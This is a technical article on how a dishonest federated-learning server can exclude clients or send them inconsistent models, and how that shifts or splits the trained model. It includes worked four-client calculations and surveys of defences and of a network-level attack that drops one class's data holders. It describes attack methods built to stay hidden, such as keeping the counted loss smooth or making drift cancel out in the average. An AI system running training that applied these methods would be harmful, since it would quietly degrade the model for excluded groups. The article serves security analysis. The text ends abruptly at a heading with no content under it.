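# Malicious servers in federated learning that exclude clients or send them inconsistent updates

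## What the server controls in federated learning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, called a client, is a device or an organisation that trains on its own data and sends back only the result. A central server selects the clients, combines what they return and distributes the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type is useful training data that they may not want to upload. By 2019, Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey that also lists proposed uses in medicine, drug discovery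 and insurance.

The clients keep their data but leave most other decisions to the server. McMahan and colleagues conceded at the start that the method still requires some trust in the server. How much trust depends on what the server could do without the clients noticing. The steps of one training cycle, called a round, show that it could do quite a lot.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and its loss $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on them. With $K$ clients and $n$ examples in total, training looks for the $w$ that minimises

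$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,F_k(w),$$

so each client counts in proportion to its data. Avent and colleagues divide a round into selection, broadcast, local computation, aggregation and model update. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe how Google ran these steps on Android phones.

The server's control begins with selecting which phones take part. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network check in with the server, which picks a few hundred out of perhaps tens of thousands and tells the others to reconnect later. Google's system made this choice by random sampling, but each phone receives only its own answer, so a rejected phone can't tell whether it lost a fair draw or was deliberately excluded.

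In the broadcast, the server sends each selected client the current parameters $w_t$ and a program to run. The client can inspect both but cannot see what other clients received. Avent and colleagues point out that phones in such a system communicate only with the server and have no clear way to open secure channels to each other without its help.

Local computation happens on the client, and it comes in two versions. In FedSGD, each client computes the gradient $g_k=\nabla F_k(w_t)$, which gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and returns it. The server then moves the model a small step the other way, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step:

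$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k .$$

The result is the same if every client takes the step itself, $w_{t+1}^{k}=w_t-\eta g_k$, and the server averages the models that come back:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

Written this way, the algorithm lets a client take more than one step. In FedAvg, a client goes through its data $E$ times in batches of $B$ examples, taking about $E\,n_k/B$ steps, and returns the trained model. McMahan and colleagues found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. With one pass and all the data in a single batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD. If only some clients take part, the sums in both versions run over those clients, and $n$ is their total number of examples.

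Both versions assume that every client started from the same $w_t$. Gradients computed at different parameters do not, in general, add up to the gradient of $f$ at any one point. For FedAvg, McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Unrelated starting points are an extreme case, so the experiment does not measure how much harm a small difference would do, but it shows that averaging depends on the server sending every client the same parameters.

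During aggregation, the server collects the updates (gradients or trained models), decides when enough have arrived, ignores late ones and applies the aggregation weights. A client can see that its upload went through, but not whether the server included it in the aggregate.

The model update then produces $w_{t+1}$, which a client sees only if the server selects it again or when the finished model ships. A phone rarely sees two rounds of the same training. Bonawitz and colleagues report that Gboard's next-word model took 3,000 rounds and 1.5 million users to train, or 500 users a round if each took part once.

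### A few organisations or millions of phones

The literature calls training on phones "cross-device" and training among organisations "cross-silo". Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) report in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that cross-silo training usually involves at most a hundred organisations, while cross-device training can involve millions of devices. Avent and colleagues list other differences that matter for catching a dishonest server. An organisation has a fixed identity in the system, is almost always available and can take part in every round. A phone has no fixed identity, probably takes part only once and often fails partway through.

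A missing client is much easier to notice when the clients are organisations. If ten hospitals train a model together and one stops receiving invitations, it knows by the next round, and its staff can ring the other nine and ask what they received. But a hospital that sends its update and gets a new model still can't tell from the exchange alone whether the server used the update.

In Google's system, an average of 6% to 10% of the selected phones dropped out, and the server typically invited 130% of the number it needed to allow for dropouts and slow phones. For a target of 500, it would invite 650 phones, and 39 to 65 of them would drop out. A server that closes the round at 500 would then discard 85 to 111 updates from phones that were working properly. Because this is normal, a dishonest server can easily hide deliberate exclusions.

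### Two kinds of misbehaviour and three meanings of "divergence"

The server can exclude a client by not selecting it, by dropping its update after it arrives, or by claiming that it disconnected. The server can also send inconsistent models, meaning different parameters or gradients for different clients in a round when all should receive the same ones. Legitimate differences don't count as inconsistent. For example, Google's server sent older phones a version of the training program converted to suit their software, and treated the versions as equivalent.

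People say that such behaviour makes the model "diverge", and they can mean three quite different things.

Divergence between copies means that the models held by different participants move apart: the distance $\lVert w^{i}_t-w^{j}_t\rVert$ between the copies of clients $i$ and $j$ grows, or at least never returns to zero. Divergence of training means that the shared model fails to settle, because its parameters blow up or keep swinging about. And sometimes the shared model settles perfectly well at the wrong point, which is a shifted limit. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, draw the line between failing to settle and settling wrongly when they classify attacks by clients: Byzantine attacks aim to stop the model from converging, poisoning attacks aim to make it converge to a wrong model. ("Byzantine"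 more generally describes a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

These outcomes can occur separately. A server could split the clients into two groups and train a different model with each. Both models might converge but remain permanently different. Or the server could exclude the same clients in every round. Every participant would then hold an identical copy, but training would minimise the average loss of the remaining clients, which is a different function from $f$. That loss would fall smoothly, so someone who watched only that loss would think the run had succeeded.

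Secure aggregation, the best-known protection against a prying server, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Each client hides its update behind random masks that the server can remove only from the total. In the version that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the sum includes every client that uploads its masked update in time, or else the whole aggregation fails. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, which in practice limits a group to hundreds, so Google's system summed updates within groups and then added the group totals without secure aggregation. A server that sees only a sum cannot drop an update because of its contents, but it still largely controls whose updates enter the sum. Avent and colleagues also note that the protocol relies on the server to behave properly while the clients exchange their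 keys.

### Why so many papers assume an honest server

Security research starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Avent and colleagues distinguish a malicious server, which can read everything clients send it and tamper with the training, from an honest-but-curious one, which can read but not tamper. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes the honest-but-curious attacker as one who cannot write and deploy new code on the server but may store and analyse whatever arrives. Excluding clients or sending them inconsistent models is tampering, so that threat model does not cover either attack.

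Much of the work on robustness makes this assumption or a stronger one. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues treat the server as honest and look for attackers among the clients, arguing that a "rational model manager" has nothing to gain from damaging its own model. Avent and colleagues note that someone who compromised the aggregator could easily attack the model, but they set this aside because the problem is much the same in ordinary distributed training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, presents security as defence against Byzantine, poisoning and Sybil attacks (in a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many clients). *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a fully trusted server and declares malicious ones out of scope. According to *Practical Feasibility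 of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), most deployed systems assume an honest-but-curious server.

Another argument for trusting the server rests on its operator's reputation. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes that the server won't collude with clients, because large organisations tend to run such servers and face far more regulation than anonymous clients do. Avent and colleagues had suggested a more careful version, in which the server can cheat but cheating is very likely to be discovered and damage the operator's reputation. That seems right, but reputation deters only cheating that clients or auditors can detect, and a client can detect very little in a plain training round.

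Some developers of these systems no longer require this much trust in the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposes that the server use secure hardware to prove to each device what code it runs. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a similar system that now trains models for Gboard. The system ties each upload to a list of programs that may process it, and outsiders can inspect the list. This improves privacy, but restricting which programs may process an upload does not by itself prove that any of them used it.

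### Who would want to cheat

The "rational model manager" argument works for an operator that owns the model, wants it to be good for everybody and fully controls its own machines, but any of these conditions can fail.

The server's operator may not own the model. A group of banks or hospitals can hire an outside company to coordinate the training, and in 2019 Avent and colleagues reported that commercial platforms were already in development. Such a company earns a fee and never uses the result, so it may lose nothing from a careless or biased average, at least until a customer finds out. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to check the parties' work, includes the server among the parties that must prove their honesty. It warns that a dishonest server can harm the clients' privacy and the benefit they get from taking part.

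An intruder, or an employee with the right access, may also compromise an honest operator's server for their own ends. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) says such a server could give some clients skewed weights, drop the updates of chosen clients, alter updates before averaging them, or favour manipulated updates from clients with which it colludes. To guard against attackers inside the data centre, Google's engineers kept individual updates in memory only, so that there was no stored log to steal. This does not stop an intruder who can change the server's code, because such an intruder does not need a log.

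Rivalry is probably the most natural motive among organisations. Avent and colleagues observe that participants in cross-silo training may be business competitors, who worry that their data will help a rival that contributes less. A competitor that runs the server, or has influence over whoever does, could leave out a rival's updates so that the model serves the rival's customers badly and the competitor's own customers well. This would be rational, because the model would be worse only for somebody else.

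Finally, a server may only want to see one client's data, which doesn't require lasting harm to the model. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a server that alters the parameters it sends out to extract more from the updates that come back, and assumes that clients apply whatever they receive without checking it. The seriousness of this threat is disputed. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) analyses attacks of this type and concludes that they cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect, especially with FedAvg and common normalisation techniques. It also offers a lightweight test that a client can run on a model before training it. This is good evidence against the threat from servers that send out strangely built models, but testing the one model a client received doesn't show which model the others received or whether the server counted anybody's update.

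These motives are inferred from incentives, not from documented attacks. The incidents that Bonawitz and colleagues report from Google's deployed system were faults: phones trained when they should not have, and at one point far more phones dropped out of training than the engineers expected. A malicious operator would also be unlikely to report its own attacks. A phone might not be able to distinguish deliberate exclusion from a fault like the drop-outs. Google discovered that problem through its own monitoring, which combined logs from across the system.

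## A four-client example of what exclusion and inconsistency do to convergence

Four clients and a model with a single parameter are enough to show how exclusion and inconsistent models affect convergence. Write the parameter as $\theta$ and give client $k$ the loss

$$F_k(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-c_k)^2,\qquad c_1=c_2=c_3=0,\quad c_4=4 .$$

A client's loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals its own $c_k$. Three clients therefore have equivalent data and the fourth has different data, like a children's hospital that trains a model with three general ones. All four hold the same number of examples, so the average loss is

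$$f(\theta)=\tfrac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}F_k(\theta)=1.5+\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\theta=1$.

Losses of this shape are a common test case. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses them to show that FedAvg can converge to the wrong point. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two clients, at 0 and 100. Neural network losses are far more complicated, but for these simple losses every limit has an exact formula.

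Client $k$'s gradient is $\theta-c_k$ and the mean gradient is $\theta-1$, so an honest round of FedSGD gives $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta(\theta_t-1)$. The distance to 1 shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ each round. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ and $\theta_0=5$, the model is within 0.03 of 1 after 50 rounds. The fourth client ends with a loss of 4.5 and the others with 0.5 each.

### Leaving out the fourth client

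Suppose the server drops the fourth client's update in every round and averages the other three. The mean gradient is now $\theta$, the update is $\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\theta_t$, and the model converges to 0 at the same speed as before. Compared with the honest run, the fourth client's loss at the limit rises from 4.5 to 8, and the mean loss rises from 1.5 to 2. The loss of each of the other three clients falls from 0.5 to 0, so any of them that controls the server has a reason to cheat.

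Nobody could detect the attack from the training loss averaged over the clients that the server counts. That loss falls from 12.5 to 0 without ever rising, while the honest run can't get below 1.5, so anyone who compared the two curves would probably prefer the dishonest run. The mean loss over all four clients falls from 9.5 to 1.5 by about round 15 and then slowly rises to 2, which is unusual, but nobody can compute that mean without the fourth client's loss.

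The fourth client can measure its own loss, which dips to 0 as $\theta$ passes 4 and then climbs to 8. In the honest run, its loss also dips and then climbs, but only to 4.5. A client with unusual data should expect a shared model to fit that data poorly, so it can't tell from its own loss whether the server excluded it or the other clients' updates outweighed its own.

How much harm exclusion does depends on how much the clients' data differ. If the server excludes client $j$ from $N$ clients of equal size, the limit moves by

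$$\frac{\bar c-c_j}{N-1},$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean of all the $c_k$. If the fourth client also had $c=0$, excluding it would change nothing. One unusual client among a thousand barely moves the limit either. But if 250 clients in a thousand have $c=4$ and the server excludes them all, the limit moves from 1 to 0, exactly as with four clients. So for a large system the thing to worry about is the exclusion of a whole group with similar data.

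### Counting it in some rounds only

The server may instead count the fourth client in a random share $q$ of rounds and divide by the number of updates it uses. The mean gradient is $\theta-1$ in the rounds that include the client and $\theta$ in the rest, so the expected model follows

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{t+1}]=(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_t]+\eta q ,$$

and its limit is $q$. The table gives the losses at that point.

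| Share of rounds that count client 4 | Expected limit | Loss of client 4 | Loss of each other client | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.125 | 0.125 | 1.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.605 | 0.005 | 1.905 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The expected model approaches $q$ smoothly. The actual model fluctuates around the expected one, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for $q=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, and the fluctuations fade if the learning rate shrinks during training. Ordinary training on random batches also fluctuates, so this is weak evidence of a malicious server.

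The formula for the limit depends on the number the server divides by. If the server always divides by four, it treats the missing gradient as zero, and the expected limit becomes $4q/(3+q)$. With $q=0.5$, the limit is 0.57 instead of 0.5, which is a little better for the fourth client but still wrong.

A server can also weaken a client without dropping anything. Wang and colleagues proved that if client $i$ takes $\tau_i$ local steps in each round, FedAvg with a small enough learning rate converges on these losses to

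$$\frac{\sum_i\tau_i c_i}{\sum_i\tau_i},$$

so the numbers of steps act as weights. They had slow devices in mind. But the server sends out the training program, so it could tell the first three clients to take ten steps and the fourth to take one. The limit would be $4/31$, or about 0.13, almost as bad as outright exclusion, although the server counted every update.

Their remedy, FedNova, divides each client's update by the number of local steps the client took before averaging, and they prove that it converges to the right objective. But *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning* (2021) finds that FedNova minimises a substitute objective, whose minimum may be far from the true one. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues let the learning rate shrink as the number of rounds grows, whereas the later analysis fixes it and finds that larger values distort the objective more.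 The limit can therefore shift even with an honest server. In the four-client example, with $\eta=0.1$, ten steps for the first three clients and one for the fourth, FedNova settles at about 1.35 instead of 1. The shift disappears if each client takes only one local step or all clients have identical losses. In this example it also disappears if all four clients take the same number of steps, because their losses have the same curvature.

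### Copies that drift apart

A server can return the averaged gradient instead of a model and let each client update its own copy. The copies stay equal if they start equal and the server is honest.

Now suppose that the server computes the true mean gradient $g_t$ but sends $g_t+\delta$ to two clients and $g_t-\delta$ to the other two. Write $\theta^-$ for the copies in the first pair, which move down, and $\theta^+$ for those in the second. Each client takes its step, and

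$$\theta^-_{t+1}=\theta^-_t-\eta(g_t+\delta),\qquad \theta^+_{t+1}=\theta^+_t-\eta(g_t-\delta).$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\theta^+_{t+1}-\theta^-_{t+1}=\theta^+_t-\theta^-_t+2\eta\delta .$$

The gap grows by $2\eta\delta$ each round. The true gradient drops out of the equation, so the growth doesn't depend on the data or on how far training has progressed. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the gap is 10 after 100 rounds.

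The average of the copies, $\bar\theta_t$, shows none of this. Each client computes its gradient at its own copy, so $g_t=\bar\theta_t-1$, and the added and subtracted $\delta$ cancel in the average:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\bar\theta_t-\eta(\bar\theta_t-1).$$

The average of the clients' models follows the same path as it would under an honest server. After 100 rounds from a start at 5, the average is 1.0001, but two clients hold a model at about $-4$ and the other two hold one at about 6. Each of these models has a mean loss of about 14 across the four clients, compared with 1.5 for the average. Both models keep moving by 0.05 a round, so neither converges.

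The clients' copies never match again because the server returns a gradient that depends only on their average, so a client whose copy is 5 too high gets no correction for it. If the server sent every client the same full model, the copies would match immediately. Replicated servers that each keep their own copy can drift apart in much the same way.

A careful client might notice that the gradients it receives level off at 0.5 or $-0.5$ instead of fading to zero. The server can avoid this by using $\delta_t=0.5/t$. The gap then grows more slowly, to about 0.52 after 100 rounds, but it still has no upper limit. Or the server can stop after a few rounds, and the gap stays as it is.

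### Different starting models

In ordinary FedSGD and FedAvg the server sends full models, so differences from earlier rounds don't accumulate in the clients' copies, but they can still affect the server's model. Suppose the server holds $\theta_t$ but sends client $k$ the model $\theta_t+e_k$, and let $e$ be the mean of the four offsets. If each client takes one local step from the model it received, the mean of their gradients is $\theta_t+e-1$.

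If the server applies the returned gradients to its own model, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta(\theta_t+e-1),$$

and the limit is $1-e$. With $e=0.1$ the model settles at 0.9. The models that clients receive are then 1 on average, so the mean gradient is zero and the server's model stops moving.

Averaging the returned models gives a very different answer, because each returned model still contains its offset:

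$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+e-\eta(\theta_t+e-1),\qquad \theta^{*}=1+\frac{e(1-\eta)}{\eta}.$$

With $e=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the limit shifts by 0.9, to 1.9. Every round adds an extra 0.1, and one local step removes only a tenth of the model's distance to 1, so the model climbs until the amount added equals the amount removed. More local steps remove more of that distance. With ten steps, $(1-\eta)^{10}\approx0.35$ replaces $1-\eta$, and the shift is only about 0.05.

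The calculation matters when the server sends clients different models for some other reason, such as learning about one client's data, because it gives the side effect on the shared model. A server that only wanted the model at 1.9 could set it to 1.9 directly.

Such a server could choose offsets that average to zero, which in this example would leave the average gradient unchanged in either version. An offset of $e_k$ changes client $k$'s gradient by exactly $e_k$, so the errors cancel when the offsets do. They cancel because all four losses have the same curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes with $\theta$.

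Give the clients the losses $\tfrac12h_k(\theta-c_k)^2$ instead, with curvatures $h_k$ of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The honest limit is now 2, because the fourth client pulls harder. An offset changes a client's gradient by $h_ke_k$, and with offsets that average to zero the limit shifts by

$$-\frac{\sum_k h_ke_k}{\sum_k h_k}.$$

If the server sends the first three clients offsets of $-0.1$ and the fourth $+0.3$, the model settles at 1.9, although the offsets average to zero. Offsets that average to zero can also shift the result when clients keep their own copies. With these curvatures, if the fourth client is in the pair that drifts upwards, the average of the copies eventually falls by about 0.017 a round instead of settling at 2.

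In a neural network, the curvature differs between clients and changes with the parameters, so exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Small offsets should still usually cause small shifts.

### Random absence and unequal absence

Clients often miss rounds in honest systems, so a large body of theory covers partial participation. Most of it assumes that absence is random in some helpful way. Suppose the server picks three of the four clients at random in each round, which leaves out as many clients per round as always excluding the fourth. The mean of the selected clients' $c_k$ is 0 when the fourth client is left out, which happens a quarter of the time, and $4/3$ otherwise. The expected mean is therefore 1, so the expected limit is correct.

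Fair sampling adds noise, which *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) measures with the factor $(n-S)/(n-1)$ for $S$ clients sampled out of $n$. The factor is zero when all clients take part and $1/3$ when three out of four do. In the example, the $c_k$ have variance 3, so the mean of three sampled clients has variance $(1/3) \cdot 3/3 = 1/3$. According to the paper's analysis, additional local steps do not amplify the sampling error.

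Unequal availability can bias FedAvg. In the two-client example of Xiang and colleagues, the right answer is 50, and they found FedAvg's expected output far from it for most combinations of availability. If the client at 0 is available in 90% of rounds and the client at 100 in 10%, independently, averaging the available clients gives about 6. Availability that varies over time can reduce accuracy even when it is the same for every client. In one of their image-classification experiments, stronger swings lowered accuracy by over 10%.

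Correlation between rounds can help, as in systems that make each client wait at least $R$ rounds after taking part. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, modelled this rule as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its recent past. They proved that a longer wait makes participation more even and reduces FedAvg's bias. In the four-client example, the server samples one client a round with probability proportional to its availability, which is 0.3 for each of the first three clients and 0.1 for the fourth. With no waiting rule, the fourth client gets a tenth of the rounds and the expected limit is 0.4. A wait of one round raises the limit to 0.5, and a wait of two to 0.67. A wait of three forces the clients to take turns, and the limit is 1. The model requires every availability to be greater than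 zero. If the fourth client's is zero, waits of one or two rounds leave the limit unchanged.

### The error that does not vanish

Wang and Ji (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation*, put the effect of all such patterns into a single term. Let $v_t^k$ be the weight the server gives client $k$ in round $t$, with each round's weights adding up to 1. Wang and Ji assume that each client's gradient changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, that the gradients clients compute from random batches are correct on average and have bounded variance, and that each client's gradient stays within a fixed distance of the overall gradient.

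They measure success by the squared gradient of $f$, which is zero at a minimum. With suitable learning rates, most of their upper bound on it vanishes as the number of rounds grows. What may remain is $\tilde\delta^2(P)$, a bound over all $\theta$ and all windows of $P$ rounds on

$$\left\|\frac1P\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+P-1}\sum_{k}v_t^k\big(\nabla F_k(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta)\big)\right\|^2 .$$

This term compares the average gradient the server used over the window with the gradient it should have used. In the four-client example, the difference under permanent exclusion is 1, so the term is 1. The true gradient at the shifted limit, $\theta=0$, is $-1$, so its square is also 1. If each window counts the fourth client in a share $q$ of its rounds, the term and the squared true gradient at the limit are both $(1-q)^2$. The term therefore measures the real error in this case, and a better proof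 could not remove it.

The term is zero if every client has the same average weight in each window, which Wang and Ji call regularised participation. They also show that the term decays as $P$ grows under several kinds of random participation, including some in which participation is dependent across rounds, provided that the clients' expected weights are equal. *Federated Learning under Periodic Client Participation and Heterogeneous Data* (2024) also allows dependent rounds but requires equal expected participation within each window.

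Wang and colleagues had found a similar error in their work on unequal local steps. If the clients should have weights $p_i$ but effectively have weights $w_i$, training minimises $\sum_iw_iF_i$ instead of $\sum_ip_iF_i$, and their bound contains the permanent term

$$2\chi^2\kappa^2,\qquad \chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(p_i-w_i)^2}{w_i},$$

where $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. They constructed a case with an error of the same order, so the term is not an artefact of the proof. It does become useless near full exclusion, because it divides by $w_i$. In the four-client example $\kappa^2$ is 4 if it must cover every possible weighting. For $q=0.5$ the term is then 1.14, against a true squared gradient of 0.25, and as $q$ approaches 0 it grows without limit while the true value only approaches 1.

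Sometimes a server accepts this kind of error openly. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) lets the server adjust the aggregation weights to keep self-interested clients taking part. Training then converges only to a neighbourhood of the right answer, partly because of the adjusted weights.

### Corrections that need an honest server

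An honest server that knows how often each client is absent can correct for the absences. If the fourth client's gradient arrives in a share $q$ of rounds, the server divides that gradient by $q$, adds the others and divides the sum by four, even in rounds when only three gradients arrive. The average gradient is again $\theta-1$, and the expected limit is 1. *Optimizing Split Federated Learning with Unstable Client Participation* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction for failed uploads in a system where clients train the first layers of a model and a server trains the rest. It assumes that uploads fail at random, with a known probability for each client.

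Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, points out that selection happens twice: some devices never enrol, for instance because their software is too old, and enrolled devices miss some rounds. Correcting only for missed rounds leaves an error of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2G^2}{\mu},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest relative error in the clients' weights, $G$ measures how much their gradients differ and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The four-client example has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$. If the server counts the fourth client in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of rounds, always divides by four and makes no correction, the mean loss at the expected limit is too high by about $0.28\,\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$. Morishita also gives a two-client construction in which an error of this order is unavoidable for the wrongly weighted objective.

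The method fails under permanent exclusion because it requires every relevant type of client to have some chance of inclusion. With $q=0$, the server would have to divide by zero. Even a small positive $q$ makes the model very noisy, because at 1% the server multiplies a rare update by 100.

Another remedy is for the server to store each client's last gradient and use it while the client is away. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that removing the bias requires information from all clients, and one of its algorithms, ACE, averages over all of them in every update. But the stored gradients have to be fairly recent. Suppose the fourth client takes part once, at $\theta=5$, where its gradient is 1, and the server then excludes it but keeps using that gradient. The model settles at $-1/3$, which is further from the right answer than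 if the server had left the client out altogether.

Xiang and colleagues' algorithm, FedSWE, needs neither stored gradients nor known probabilities. It makes clients compensate for missed work and mixes their updates more evenly, and it converges without a permanent error. Clients may be unavailable for a while, but the proof assumes that each one's availability, averaged over every window of some fixed length, stays above a positive number. It also assumes that absences are independent across clients and rounds.

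A malicious server can break any of these conditions. It also runs the aggregation, so it can leave the correction out. I would therefore not count any of these methods as a defence against a malicious server, however well they handle flat batteries and bad connections.

### When the server chooses who is absent

The negative results still hold when the server is malicious. *Anarchic Federated Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies clients that join whenever they like, assuming only that they participate independently of each other. It proves that for some losses and some pattern of participation, every algorithm ends with a squared gradient of at least the order of $\sigma_G^2$, where $\sigma_G$ bounds how far a client's gradient can lie from the overall one. In the four-client example $\sigma_G^2$ is 9, because the fourth client's gradient differs from the mean by 3. If the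 server counts only the fourth client, the model settles at 4, where the true gradient is 3 and its square is exactly 9. No algorithm can make up for data that never influenced any update it received. A malicious server can deliberately produce the worst participation pattern, which would occur in an honest system only through very bad luck.

Wang and Ji's bound also holds if the server fixes the pattern in advance, because they state it for a given pattern, which need not be random. But the clients no longer have any reason to expect $\tilde\delta^2(P)$ to be small. The results showing that it shrinks under random participation don't apply, since the server doesn't have to choose clients at random.

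Regularised participation is more useful against an adversary because it doesn't rely on chance. If clients could check that each of them had the same total weight in every window of $P$ rounds, they wouldn't need to trust the server's random numbers. The server could still choose the order within a window, but this has little effect when the learning rate is small. If it counts one client's update per round and always puts the fourth client last, the model ends up cycling between 0.85 and 1.16 with $\eta=0.1$, and between 0.985 and 1.015 with $\eta=0.01$.

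A server that can read the updates before deciding which to use can bias the model even if it counts every client equally often. Suppose all four clients have $c=0$, so that their data no longer differ, and each returns its gradient plus random noise of $+1$ or $-1$, as training on small batches might produce. With an honest server, the model settles at 0 on average. If the server uses only the updates with noise of $-1$, the mean gradient is $\theta-1$ and the model settles at 1, although over time each client is counted in half the rounds. The theorem does not cover this server, because selecting updates by their noise makes the gradients it uses incorrect on average. Secure aggregation would prevent this particular attack by hiding the individual updates, but the clients would still need evidence that the server had included each of them equally often.

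## Dropping the clients that hold one class of data

In the four-client example, exclusion changes a single number. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) measures its effect on classifiers trained on images and text. The attacker operates from the network rather than the server, and might compromise a router, jam a wireless link or divert internet traffic. It discards the updates of a few chosen clients to make the model fail on one class of data while working normally on the rest. One example in the paper is a government that wants to censor a word-prediction model in a minority language, whose speakers may live in one region and depend on the same part of the network.

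### Why a malicious server can do at least as much

The attacker has to know who takes part in each round, obtain the shared model after each round, and stop the chosen updates. A network attacker identifies the participants by watching traffic and gets the model by joining the training as a client. A malicious server already knows the participants and has the model, and it can ignore updates instead of intercepting them. Either attacker also needs some examples of the target class to test the model on. A server's operator probably has these, since somebody has to evaluate the model.

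Severi and colleagues consider plain and encrypted traffic. With plain traffic, the attacker reads every client's update. They don't expect this in practice and include it to find the maximum damage, but a malicious server without secure aggregation already has this access. With encrypted traffic, the attacker sees which clients took part and the resulting shared model, but no individual updates. A server under secure aggregation knows about the same, as they point out when discussing how an honest server could defend itself.

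The comparison probably understates what a server can do. Unlike a network attacker, a server chooses each round's clients. It could put suspected clients together in one round and leave them all out of the next, which should help it find the ones it wants sooner. A server also sees every client. In one FashionMNIST experiment, a network attacker that could observe only 20 of 60 clients still cut accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value.

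### Finding the right clients

Write $D^*$ for the attacker's sample of the target class and $\ell(f,D^*)$ for the loss of a model $f$ on it. With plain traffic, the attacker takes the model $f_t^j$ that client $j$ returns in round $t$ and compares it with the shared model from before the round:

$$L_t^j=\ell(f_{t-1},D^*)-\ell(f_t^j,D^*).$$

A large positive value means client $j$'s training made the model better at the target class. The attacker averages each client's values over the rounds that client joined, and from some round onwards it drops the updates of the clients with the highest averages. It can keep revising which clients it drops as training continues.

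With encrypted traffic, the attacker has to use the new shared model $f_t$ in place of $f_t^j$, so every client in the round gets the same value. A client with no data from the target class then gets credit whenever it shares a round with clients that have some. Suppose that 15 of 60 clients hold the target class and the server picks 10 clients a round. On average, a holder's rounds include 3.1 holders, counting itself, and any other client's rounds include 2.3. The attacker has to detect this small difference from few observations, because each client takes part in only one round in six.

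When the attacker can read individual updates, it mostly has to wait for the holders to turn up. With $n$ clients, $m$ of them in each round and $k$ holders, Severi and colleagues calculate that the first $k_N$ holders appear after about

$$\frac{n}{m}\left(H_k-H_{k-k_N}\right)$$

rounds, where $H_i=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1i$ and $H_0=0$. That gives about 2 rounds for five of the fifteen holders and about 20 for all of them. In the experiments on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, the attacker had indeed identified all 15 by round 20. With encrypted traffic it had found 9 by then, and an average of 11.75 by round 70. Fifteen random guesses would get 3.75 right.

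The paper's theoretical estimate of the attacker's accuracy on encrypted traffic is much lower than these results. It uses only the rounds that contain no holder, each of which rules out ten clients. Such rounds are rare. The paper puts their share at roughly 5.6%, though the exact figure is 4.2%. After 26 rounds, an estimated 30% of the names on the attacker's list would be right, compared with 25% from guessing. The actual list for DBPedia was 67% right after 30 rounds. Averaging does better because it also uses the difference between rounds with many holders and rounds with few.

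The attacker had more trouble with EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits divided among 100 clients. With encrypted traffic, it had found only 7 of the 15 holders by round 70. Severi and colleagues suggest that the classes in the more complex datasets are more distinct, so the model forgets the target class in rounds without holders and its loss jumps. This can't be the main reason, because such rounds make up 18% of the total in this EMNIST setting and only 4% in the DBPedia one. The explanation works better if the model also forgets a little in rounds with few holders.

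### What happens when five clients disappear

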